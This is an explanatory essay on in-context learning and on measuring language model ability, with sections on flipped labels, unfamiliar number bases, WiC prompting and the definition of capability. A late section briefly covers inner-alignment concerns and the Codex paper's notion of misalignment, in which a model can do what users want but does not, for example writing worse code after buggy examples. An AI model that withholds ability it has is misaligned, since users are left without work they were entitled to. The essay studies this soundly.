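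*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that this can be reversed by training models on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels. Afterwards, the models followed flipped labels much better, although the training had included none. The instruction-tuned models' failure to swap their answers therefore came partly from a tendency that further training could change. Small models still have trouble following flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched the flipped labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of film reviews, about the same as guessing.

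### Why random labels do so little harm

Model size partly explains why random labels barely mattered in one study while flipped labels mattered a great deal in the other. The largest model that Min and colleagues tested was GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues agreed that models up to that size rely mostly on what they learned in pretraining.

Flipped labels also give consistent evidence for one alternative rule, which random labels do not. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the swapped one, and each demonstration multiplies the odds by three in favour of whichever meaning it fits. Sixteen random labels, eight right and eight wrong, cancel out and leave the odds at 10,000 to 1. Sixteen flipped labels multiply the odds in favour of the swap by 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, making the swap about 4,300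 times as likely as the usual meaning.

This model fully accounts for the link, yet random labels don't change its answer. Min and colleagues' main result therefore can't show on its own that a model ignores the link. Their prompts with all-wrong labels are more informative. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification on those prompts, which suggests that even a fairly small model used the labels a little.

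The same arithmetic may explain why model size and K matter. If each demonstration multiplies the odds by only 1.5, sixteen flipped labels still leave the usual meaning 15 times more likely, and the model needs 23 of them before it changes its answer. Random labels rarely split evenly between right and wrong. If larger models give each label more weight, random labels should hurt them more, because they will sometimes follow an accidental majority of wrong labels.

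Pan and colleagues found this pattern. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, four of Meta's LLaMA and six of OPT, an earlier Meta family, on 16 classification datasets. They ran each dataset with correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as 0 and 1. They used the score with random labels to measure recognition and the score with abstract labels to measure learning. Because the models associated "0" with "negative", the researchers reassigned the numbers for each test item.

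Recognition was already present in the smallest models. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points. Larger models and more demonstrations barely changed the score with random labels, but both raised the score with abstract labels. The rise was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 did as well with abstract labels as with real ones.

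This result is stronger evidence of learning than the flipped-label test, but the two are compatible, because GPT-3 could learn a new name for a category without being able to reliably override an old one. The learning is modest, however. There are only two ways to assign 0 and 1 to two categories, so once the model has identified the task as sentiment, the demonstrations need to supply very little information. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might link the new symbols to concepts from its training, and that one could consider this an advanced form of recognition.

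### Arithmetic in unfamiliar bases

Following a new rule is harder for a model than using a new label. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on two-digit addition in bases other than ten, a test close to nostalgebraist's "fake arithmetic".

In base 9, the digits go from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine. To add 38 and 45, we start with 8 + 5, which is thirteen, or one nine and four left over. We write 4 and carry 1, and the next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. The answer is 84, whereas in base 10 it is 83. The method is the same in both bases, so a model with a general grasp of addition should be able to add in either.

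The prompt stated the base and asked the model to think step by step. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues added demonstrations that showed the working. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Demonstrations | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
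| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could follow the instruction to work in base 9, giving the correct next whole number after a given one 90% of the time. But without demonstrations it got fewer than 40% of the base 9 sums right. The gap between base 10 and base 9 grew with longer numbers. On four-digit sums, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9.

Familiarity with a base clearly mattered. When the prompt did not ask for steps, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Difficulty can't explain that gap, because the two bases are about equally hard to work in, but base 8 is much more common in computing. Other bases might also be harder than base 10, and Wu and colleagues pointed out that sums in base 9 tend to have more digits.

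The demonstrations helped a great deal, but the pattern differed between bases. In base 8, one worked sum raised accuracy by 37 points and the next 15 sums added less than 3. GPT-4 seems to have already had this skill, with the first example prompting it to use it. In base 9, accuracy rose gradually from 38.6% to 88.4%, which is consistent with the model learning a less familiar procedure. The curves alone can't prove this, because a model that already partly knew the procedure might also improve gradually. In bases 11 and 16, accuracy fell with a single demonstration, possibly because these bases use letters as extra digits.

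GPT-4's scores with step-by-step prompting levelled off below its base 10 score, so Wu and colleagues doubted that more demonstrations would close the gap. They found similar losses on other tasks, which they ran without demonstrations.

| Task | Change to the rules | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a short program returns | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
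| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows a different rule | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |

The chess score is close to the 50% that guessing would give, even though GPT-4 always named the new starting squares correctly. On most tasks, however, it did better than chance under the changed rules. Models that were better at the usual version also tended to be better at the changed one. Wu and colleagues therefore described reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. A model can have a partly general method that works best under the conditions most common in its training data.

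Later models have done better with number bases than GPT-4 did in 2023, so its weakness was not a fixed limit of language models. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, both solved every problem in an experiment with non-decimal bases, whether the symbols were the letters A to D or randomly chosen tokens.

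Other conflicts with familiar knowledge still caused errors in 2026. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) reports how much accuracy models lose when a database contains altered facts. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing on questions that only required looking up an entry, but it lost 10.1 and 18.9 points on two harder levels, which involve combining tables or longer reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B lost 1.6 points on lookups and 20.3 on the middle level. The models could evidently read the altered facts, but they were more likely to use familiar ones instead when the question took several steps.

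### Hundreds of demonstrations

GPT-3's context window rarely had room for more than 100 demonstrations. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the much longer window of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to try hundreds and sometimes thousands. On a financial sentiment test with rearranged labels, the model did poorly with a few demonstrations, but with many it came close to its accuracy with the usual labels. It also learned to classify long lists of numbers. A model that fails to override its training at K = 16 or 32 may therefore only need more demonstrations.

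A high score with many demonstrations doesn't show that the model has worked out the rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested whether models had done so by asking them to state the rule as well as apply it. Each input had seven or eight attributes, each with a value of low, medium or high. A hidden rule used at most four of them, for example requiring one to be high and another to be low or medium. The prompt had 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers checked that only one rule could fit them all.

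The four models, which had 24 to 72 billion weights, labelled 67 to 83% of new inputs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers applied each model's stated rule to the same inputs, accuracy was only 50 to 63%, and about a third of the answers that the model had originally got right became wrong. The models almost never gave a correct rule, and typically listed nearly all of the attributes, about seven, as relevant.

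The hidden rules were arbitrary, so the models must have learned something new from the examples, though probably less than the full rule. Comparing each new input with similar examples could give scores in this range, and a model that worked that way would have no rule to state. But people can follow a pattern that they can't put into words, so a model that states the rule incorrectly may still have used it to make its predictions.

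Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, but training did. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 7 billion weights, both to state rules and to apply them. It then correctly stated 97% of new rules and labelled 98% of inputs. It did almost as well on two types of rule it had not been trained on. The larger models' failure was therefore not a basic limit of the technology. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025.

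In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) argued that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, then ran a large set of experiments to find out how well it works. The experiments controlled for memorisation, the wording of the prompt and differences between the demonstrations and the test items. With more demonstrations, accuracy depended less on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. But the models were sensitive to test items that differed from the demonstrations, especially with step-by-step prompts. They also did well on some tasks and badly on others with a similar formal structure. De Wynter concluded that the models do learn from prompts but generalise in a limited way, by picking up regularities in the text.

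### Attention heads for recognition and for learning

If recognition and learning are different processes, they might depend on different parts of the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialise in one or the other. They studied six models with 3 to 34 billion weights, including Llama 3, using eight demonstrations per prompt.

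A transformer scores each possible next token by comparing its final vector with a vector u for that token. Each head adds its own output, a, to that final vector. Yang and colleagues calculated two scores for every head:

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average over wrong labels w of a · (u_correct − u_w) / ‖Pa‖

P keeps only the part of the output that lies in the space of the label vectors, and ‖Pa‖ is the length of that part. A head gets a high recognition score if it strongly affects the labels as a group, and a high learning score if it favours the correct label over the others.

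As a simplified example, suppose the review is positive and a head adds 3 to the score for "positive" and 3 to the score for "negative". Its recognition score is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2, and its learning score is 0. The head makes the model answer with one of the two labels but doesn't favor the correct one. A head that adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative" has a recognition score of 1.4 and a learning score of 2/1.4, or 1.4.

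The researchers then removed the 3% of heads with the highest scores for each type. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that matched an available label fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30 points, but the model still gave one of the labels about 90% of the time, though often the wrong one.

Induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads, and removing them had a similar effect to removing the recognition heads. This suggests that induction heads mainly help the model find the available labels in classification. The recognition heads were largely the same from task to task, while the learning heads varied.

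Yang and colleagues also added the output of the recognition heads to prompts with no demonstrations, which raised accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations. On these datasets, the models had evidently failed without demonstrations mainly because they lacked information about which labels to use, much as GPT-3 had on WiC. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed labels, the learning heads helped more than the recognition heads.

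The name "learning heads" may be too strong. These heads attend mostly to the new text, and a head that recognises praise and makes "positive" more likely could be using knowledge from training. But removing the heads also hurt performance when the demonstrations had arbitrary labels such as 0 and 1. Removing them had little effect when the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no link between text and label to learn. Both results suggest that the heads use the link in the prompt.

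Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, found that the information about which task to do can occupy a small part of a model's internal activity. They gave Llama-3-8B demonstrations of a factual relation, then corrupted them so that they no longer showed a consistent relation, which lowered accuracy. Restoring about 70 of the activity's 4,096 dimensions to their values under the intact prompt recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and restoring all the others recovered none. Inserting the activity for a different relation made the model answer according to that relation.

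This fits task recognition well. The demonstrations select a relation, and the weights supply the facts. It is weaker evidence about new tasks, because the model had already learned the relations and facts. Tang and colleagues also cautioned that the whole mechanism isn't necessarily small just because a small subspace carries the task information.

### Learning new material from a long prompt

Most of these experiments use simple labels or rules, which makes them easy to interpret but unlike most uses of a language model. *CL-bench* (2026), from researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether models can learn from long documents written by experts. The documents contain material that models are unlikely to have seen, such as the rules of an invented system or the results of an experiment. A model passes a task only if it meets all of the task's detailed criteria.

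The ten models in the original study passed 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, passed 23.7%. They had particular trouble when they had to discover a rule from data rather than apply one stated in the document. These figures look worse than they might otherwise because an answer that misses even one criterion counts as a failure. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these early 2026 scores may understate what current models can do.

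### GPT-3 and later models

For GPT-3, the evidence from ordinary benchmarks favours recognition over learning. It was nearly as accurate with random labels as with correct ones, and it reached its full accuracy with invented labels only for categories it had already learned. But its answers still depended on the link between inputs and labels, as 32 demonstrations with flipped labels were enough to bring its accuracy down to chance. The experiments do not show GPT-3 learning a complicated new rule from scratch.

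Models released since 2022 can clearly do more than recognize familiar tasks. The best evidence is their success with flipped labels and with arbitrary rules about numbers and attributes, where relying on familiar answers would score no better than chance. They still use recognition whenever it works, so prompts with ordinary labels are almost useless for measuring how well current models can learn.

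The current limits are harder to determine, because researchers ran most of the controlled tests on models that are at least a year old, and unfamiliar number bases were a serious obstacle for GPT-4 but no obstacle for o1-mini about two years later. The losses on altered databases suggest that models now struggle less with taking in a new rule or fact than with retaining it through several steps of reasoning.

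## Whether a model has a fixed level of ability

Before GPT-3, researchers usually treated a trained model as having one level of skill at each task, because there was only one natural way to test a fine-tuned model.

GPT-3 has no default level of ability. On the development set of WiC, a word-meaning task, the largest model scored 0% with no demonstrations, 48.6% with one and 55.3% with 32. The weights were the same each time, and none of these scores is obviously GPT-3's real level. Within months, a user reached 69% with different prompts.

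### The best score as a lower bound

To describe such results, one can make the prompt part of the measurement:

S(θ, t, x)

S is the average score of a model with weights θ on task t. The procedure x turns each test item into a prompt, including the instructions, layout and demonstrations. The older assumption was that S is about the same for every sensible x, so x can be left out.

Suppose someone has tried m prompts, x₁ to x_m. The best of their scores can't be higher than the best score over all possible prompts:

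max over x₁, …, x_m of S(θ, t, x) ≤ max over all x of S(θ, t, x)

The right-hand side is the highest score the model can reach through prompting alone, with its weights unchanged. Nobody can calculate it, because there are too many possible prompts. The left-hand side, the model's best score so far, is a lower bound on it, and each new prompt can only raise that bound or leave it unchanged. Reynolds and McDonell raised the bound for translation on the model Curie when their colon prompt beat their reruns of the GPT-3 paper's format.

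The argument has to exclude some prompts, because a prompt that contains the answers would give a perfect score and show nothing about the model. The inequality also applies to true average scores, while researchers only have scores on a limited number of test items.

### How choosing the best prompt inflates the score

When several prompts are tested, the highest score is usually too high, because the winning prompt tends to be one that was lucky on those particular items. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) gives an example using the 273 Winograd puzzles, each with two possible answers. A program that guesses at random has a 4 to 5% chance of scoring above 55%. With ten such programs, there is a 37% chance that at least one scores above 55%.

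If m prompts all have the same true accuracy s and their errors are independent, the best measured accuracy on n items will average about

s + c × √(s(1 − s)/n)

where c is about 1.5 for ten prompts and 2.5 for a hundred. On WiC's 638 development pairs, the best of ten prompts that only guess would average 53%, and the best of a hundred would average 55%. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because different prompts for the same model tend to fail on many of the same items.

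WiC may be an example. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 55.3% on the development set but 49.4% on the hidden test set. If they chose the phrasing with the best development score, luck could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it unless they tried a great many phrasings.

The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of items and report its score on another. That score is a fair estimate of how well the model does with that prompt, and the lower-bound argument applies again.

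### WiC after the GPT-3 paper

nostalgebraist had cited WiC as a task on which few-shot prompting had levelled off far below fine-tuning. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that a user named Matt Brockman had closed half the gap by changing the prompt, without any fine-tuning. Gwern's essay on GPT-3 goes further, stating that better prompts can bring WiC above 70%.

Both claims seem to go back to one experiment from August 2020. OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023), from the company where Brockman later worked, recalls that a developer posted the method on "an obscure wiki" that year without a readable write-up. The method splits each WiC item into three steps, each with its own prompt:

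1. A character called Tom says the first sentence, and GPT-3 completes a statement that the word in question "is another word for" something. Ten earlier definitions, which GPT-3 had written for other sentences, show the format.
2. GPT-3 does the same for the second sentence. The first definition stays in the prompt, so that GPT-3 can easily repeat it if the meaning is the same.
3. The last prompt attributes one definition to Tom and the other to a character called Jerry, and asks whether they are basically saying the same thing. It includes eight solved examples.

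In one item, a company agrees to "meet the cost" of repairs, and a paper may "meet the requirements" for a degree. GPT-3 defined the first "meet" as "pay" or "to cover" and the second as "comply" or "to satisfy".

GPT-3 got 442 of the 638 development pairs right, or 69.3%. It was right on 71% of the pairs where the meaning was the same and 67% of those where it differed, so it was not just favouring one answer. The figure of more than 70% holds only for the nouns, at 71.6%, while verbs reached 65.4%. Whether the new prompts closed "half the gap" depends on the top score used for comparison. They closed a little over half the gap between guessing and 85%, which Gwern gives as the best score at the time, but about three-quarters of the gap between guessing and 76.1%, the best score in the GPT-3 paper's own table.

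The improvement is 14 points, measured from 55.3% rather than 49.4%, because the 49.4% comes from the hidden test. A note left over from another run gives 67.2%, so Brockman tested at least two versions on the same pairs. Choosing the best of a few versions could add 2 or 3 points by luck, but not 14.

In *Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, Brockman (2023) tested the original GPT-3 again, along with its successors, using simpler prompts. In a single answer, GPT-3 described both meanings and then judged whether they were similar. The table shows the original model's results on the development set for each prompt.

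| Prompt | Solved examples of the task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper | 0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3 paper | 1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3 paper | 32 | 55.3 |
| Three steps, 2020 | 8 | 69.3 |
| Plain text, 2023 | 10 | 60 |
| JSON, a structured data format, 2023 | 10 | 57 |
| Imitation computer code, 2023 | 10 | 55 |
| Imitation computer code, 2023 | 0 | 47 |

The 2023 scores are well below the 2020 one, so the three-step procedure mattered, and having GPT-3 write out the meanings was not enough. The best format also varied by model. A successor, text-davinci-002, scored 39% with plain text and 65% with imitation code. Guessing would give 50%, so the 39% suggests a problem with the form of its answers, not just poor judgement about words. OthersideAI later added GPT-4, which scored 74 or 75% in all three formats with examples. Brockman warned that newer models might have seen the development set in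 training.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports WiC scores for a Microsoft and NVIDIA model with three times as many weights as GPT-3. The test used an ordinary question and took as the answer whichever of "yes" and "no" the model assigned the higher probability. The model scored 48.6% with no examples and 58.5% with several. The score with no examples supports the view that GPT-3's 0% was a problem of answer format. On this task, using a better procedure with GPT-3 raised the score more than tripling the number of weights did with an ordinary prompt.

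Human annotators agreed with one another about 80% of the time on WiC, according to *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021), so that is roughly the highest score anyone could expect. The paper also reports that a program can get 76.1% of the test set right without understanding the sentences. Most of the sentences come from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists example sentences under each meaning of a word. The program looks them up, which identifies both meanings in about half of the items, and guesses on the rest. GPT-3 could have gained some of its accuracy from dictionary text in its training data, though nobody has checked this.

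Also, the 69.3% may not measure GPT-3's ability alone. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist agreed that the GPT-3 paper had used a poor prompt for WiC, but argued that once people refine prompts by hand, the score belongs to a combined system of human and machine. In this case, it is fairly clear that GPT-3 supplied the definitions and comparisons, since the prompts gave no information about the test words. Brockman supplied the plan of defining first and comparing afterwards. The result shows that GPT-3 could tell word meanings apart when given this plan, but not that it would have found the plan on its own.

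### Gwern's principle

Gwern drew a general rule from cases like this: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Sampling means having the model generate text and reading the result. If GPT-3 answers well under some prompt, the knowledge must be in its weights, but bad answers may be due to the prompt. Gwern therefore held that what matters is whether any prompt works, and that critics who report a failure should show that they tried several prompts.

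The essay compares this to giving a child an IQ test. A psychologist has to build rapport, check that the child knows the language well and notice whether the child is frightened or bored. A child can easily do badly on purpose but is unlikely to do very well by accident, so a low score from an uncooperative child is weak evidence about the child's intelligence. Surveys have a similar problem. About 4% of respondents may agree that lizard people rule the earth, but few readers would conclude that those people can't reason.

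Like the child, GPT-3 can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, though it does not refuse or get bored. Gwern lists four common reasons: a context window that is too short, a bad prompt, tokens that hide the spelling of words or numbers, and random sampling that picks an unlikely continuation. Gwern reports that writing numbers with commas, which changes how they divide into tokens, greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic.

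Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has a skill than failing is that it lacks one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model with the skill passes with 40% of sensible prompts, and a model without it passes with 1%, by luck. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 40, while a failure multiplies them by only 0.60/0.99, or about 0.6.

This also shows where the principle is too strong. One success proves nothing when a test offers only two options, as Marcus and Davis's grape juice prompt did. A model's ability can also be partial. Commenters on LessWrong discussed a case in which GPT-3 explains gravity using general relativity 10% of the time, uses Newton's theory 20% of the time and gives an irrelevant answer otherwise. The correct theory comes up far more often than it would by chance, but they found no clear sense in which GPT-3 does or does not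 understand gravity.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

If a failure can always be blamed on the prompt, nobody can prove that a model such as GPT-3 lacks an ability, and someone could keep claiming it has a hidden ability no matter how many tests it fails. There are three ways to limit this problem, but each provides weaker evidence rather than proof.

The simplest approach is to state how hard someone searched for a working prompt. In the example above, each failure multiplies the odds by about 0.6, so ten independent failures multiply them by about 0.007. That makes the skill unlikely, though still possible. A useful report of failure would give the number of prompts, who wrote them, how much time they spent and the best score. But this calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If all ten prompts present words in a form that hides their spelling from the model,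 they share one flaw, and ten failures count for little more than one. WiC is another reason for caution, since Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings before Brockman found a procedure that worked.

Fine-tuning can serve as a second test of the same weights. nostalgebraist compared it to putting food at the end of a maze so that a mouse will use whatever skill it has to get there. GPT-3's training rewarded it for predicting what a writer would say next, mistakes included, so it may give a wrong answer even if its weights support the right one. Fine-tuning rewards right answers directly. nostalgebraist concluded that prompting vastly understates a model's knowledge.

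The same essay identifies a bias in the opposite direction, which affects comparisons between models of different sizes. A few-shot score depends on both how often the model identifies the task and how often it then answers correctly. Suppose two models both get 60% of answers right once they have identified the task. If the small one identifies it 30% of the time and the large one 90%, and neither scores anything otherwise, their scores will be 18% and 54%. A reader would conclude that the large model was three times as good at the task, when it was only better at recognising it.

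nostalgebraist saw two possible reasons why few-shot GPT-3 had only roughly matched the much smaller BERT-Large. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its few-shot scores showed, or all those extra weights had added hardly any intelligence. The essay at first maintained that nobody knew which. A later note withdrew this, because a method called P-tuning had made GPT-style models competitive on SuperGLUE with BERT models of similar size. P-tuning uses training to adjust the numbers that represent the prompt, instead of having a person choose its words. nostalgebraist did not know of similar results for a model as large as GPT-3.

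Fine-tuning is also an imperfect test, because it might teach the skill instead of revealing it. GPT-3's large gain on MNLI after fine-tuning took hundreds of thousands of examples, so it doesn't establish what the original weights could do. nostalgebraist thought the danger was small, since adjusting only the bias terms, a small subset of the weights, can bring most of the benefit. Such a change seems more likely to strengthen patterns the model already recognises than to create new ones. One compromise is to report how much fine-tuning was needed, since a skill that appears after a tiny amount was probably there already.

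The third method is to check the probability the model gives each possible answer. Gwern did this with parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. GPT-3 had to answer 0 or 1, and the API (the service through which users ran the model) showed the probability of each. The probabilities stayed almost exactly at 50:50 however many examples Gwern added, with no sign of few-shot learning.

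This is stronger evidence than a list of wrong answers. A model that has begun to pick up a rule might raise the probability of the right answer from 50% to 55%, and someone reading 20 sampled answers would be unlikely to notice. The change would be visible in the probabilities, but none appeared, so the failure can't be due to random sampling, and more examples of the same kind seemed unlikely to help. But the test covers only one way of posing the problem. Gwern noted elsewhere that GPT-3 can fail a problem when it has to answer immediately but solve it when it writes out the steps, which the parity prompts did not let it do.

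### Philosophical accounts of model ability

Philosophers have long argued over what it means to say a person can do something, and some have applied their answers to language models. The first step is to separate the model from the conditions of the test. On one proposal, the model is just the function its weights compute, and the prompt, the sampling method and even the division of text into tokens are background conditions. They are like the lighting when an expert is trying to spot forged vases, since poor light makes the expert do worse without taking away the expertise.

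On the simplest analysis, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably. This is close to Gwern's principle, with "reliably" added to exclude a program that produces random tokens, which will eventually give any correct answer.

However, a model can reliably give the right answer without having the ability being tested. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model will answer 57 every time, which is the right sum, but this would not count as addition. A vase expert who had memorised which of the test vases were forged would also have a perfect record, but could not detect a new forgery. In a real case of the same kind, BERT classifies one sentence as implying another whenever they share the same words.

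A second analysis deals with this by adding a condition. It adapts an idea that goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore, that a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try. For a language model it becomes:

A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task.

"Attempt" does not imply that the model has intentions. One proposed test of whether a model is attempting addition is to change the numbers and the wording separately. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model told to output 57 fails because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57, but it fails because its answer varies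 when only the wording changes.

Under this analysis, demonstrations make the model more likely to attempt the intended task instead of continuing the text in some other way. The Bayesian account describes them similarly. GPT-3's zero-shot outputs on WiC were apparently not attempts at the task, so under this analysis they are not evidence about its ability. The analysis also implies that a fair comparison of two models may need a different prompt for each, since the models may perform best with different prompts.

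The account has trouble with a model that never attempts something. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, and on this account the training changes what the model attempts but leaves the ability in place. That is plausible as long as some unusual prompt still produces the harmful text. If no prompt could, most people would say the ability was gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers had raised the same objection to Moore's account of what people can do. One repair is to require that the model be reasonably likely to do something that would lead to success.

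The proposed test is also hard to apply to translation, because it needs a change to the input that shouldn't matter, and almost any change to the input changes the correct output. And it could not settle Marcus and Davis's broader claim about understanding, because no test of outputs can distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs.

### Emergent abilities and the prompt

If ability depends on the prompt, so do claims about the model size at which an ability appears. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is an example, but the model scored less than half as high without the 50 solved sums in its prompt.

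In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued that earlier studies had failed to separate what a model can do on its own from what it can do with the help of a technique such as few-shot prompting. After more than 1,000 experiments, they concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. They extended this explanation to instruction-tuned models, which do many tasks without examples. In their view, instruction tuning lets a model use the same mechanism when it gets an instruction instead of examples.

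The experiments support the claim that prompting and instruction tuning account for many of the sudden gains, but it is less clear that the abilities are therefore not real. On the lower-bound argument, a score that needs 50 examples still shows something about the weights, because smaller models given the same examples did far worse. The dispute is partly over whether "the model can add" should mean that it adds when asked or that it adds under some prompt. In-context learning also improved with size on some of the GPT-3 paper's tasks, so using it to explain other gains leaves that improvement unexplained.

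### Responses from safety researchers

Among people worried about the risks of advanced AI, Rohin Shah thought the GPT-3 paper gave some empirical support to concerns about inner alignment, the problem that training might produce a network with a goal different from the one its developers intended. Those concerns assume that a network can learn to carry out a general process, such as optimisation, without anyone designing it to. Shah took GPT-3 as evidence that networks learn to reason generally, but not that they search for ways to achieve a goal.

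Daniel Kokotajlo, who also wrote about AI risk, reported raising the probability that developers could keep scaling up language models from 60% to 90%, and the probability of being within five years of some sort of transformative AI from about 20% to 30%. Kokotajlo's gut feeling changed more than these estimates did, after half expecting some unknown catch to stop the trend and seeing none appear. Another commenter raised the probability that current techniques would lead to superintelligence from under 30% to over 60%, because of the sudden gains on some tasks and the arithmetic results.

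The other lesson was that a model's ordinary output may not show what it can do. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed research on models that could outperform people at a specific task but don't do so by default. Medical advice was a central example. GPT-3's training text contained far more about illness than most people have read, but the model was trained to continue text, so it might repeat common misconceptions instead of giving the best advice it could. Someone who knows less than the model can't easily tell whether it has given its best answer, so Cotra suggested practising on tasks where experts could check the results afterwards.

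*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, used the same distinction to define misalignment. It called a system misaligned if it can do what people want but does not, and merely incompetent if it cannot. A model counted as capable if someone could get it to do the task by changing the prompt, or by fine-tuning it on far less data than it was originally trained on. In the paper's example, Codex wrote worse code when the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it was correct, and the gap grew with model size. Larger models are better at predicting text, and that includes continuing bad code in the same style.

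By this definition, GPT-3's weakness on WiC is closer to misalignment, since Brockman showed that a different prompt could get much better answers. But the Codex paper also gives a stricter version, which requires the model to be able to infer what the user wants. A prompt with no demonstrations may not have given GPT-3 enough information to do that, in which case the poor result was due to the prompt.

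Other readers saw little reason to change their minds. After using all four sizes of GPT-2 at length and seeing them do similar tricks, nostalgebraist described GPT-3 as "my old, goofy friend with another lovely makeover". In the same response, nostalgebraist said that spending a few days labelling examples for the exact problem usually worked better than any method without them. The chief technology officer of an AI start-up wrote that scaling up existing designs alone would not lead to general intelligence. A commenter on another forum thought GPT-3 looked like a broad, flexible service that did what it was asked, not a step towards a general intelligence that would come up with its own tasks.

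### Definitions in 2026

Researchers now often build the prompt into the definition of an ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if the model's average score, taken over many questions and many prompts, is clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording:

average over q and p of m(M; q, p) ≥ τ

The paper distinguishes latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, from absent ones, which need further training.

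The formula uses an average where Gwern's principle uses a maximum, so they can give different results. If one prompt in 20 gets 70% on a yes-or-no task and the rest get 50%, the average is 51%. Gwern would count the ability as shown, but under the formula 51% might not be enough. The average is more useful for estimating how well the model will do for ordinary users, and the maximum for estimating what a determined user could get out of it.

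*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a given problem within a fixed computing budget. Success is practically impossible when that probability is below a tiny value ε, and reliable when it is above a larger value δ. The upper threshold keeps lucky guesses from counting as ability. The LessWrong example of general relativity at 10% would fall between the two, among problems the model solves only some of the time. Including the budget in the definition makes it possible to test a claim that a model cannot solve a problem.

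*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a more practical approach because it aims to determine what training data a model needs. It defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. By this definition, neither a benchmark score nor a single failure is enough to judge a capability. One wrong answer could come from ambiguous wording or from a program that misread the output.

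Each of these definitions leads to a different description of GPT-3's results on WiC. The ability was latent in the sense of *The Master Key Hypothesis*, because Brockman's prompts brought it out without training. It was hardly a stable pattern, since the four multi-example formats besides the three-step one scored between 55 and 60%. Whether GPT-3 could reliably solve any particular pair is unknown, because the published results give one answer per pair, not a probability of success.
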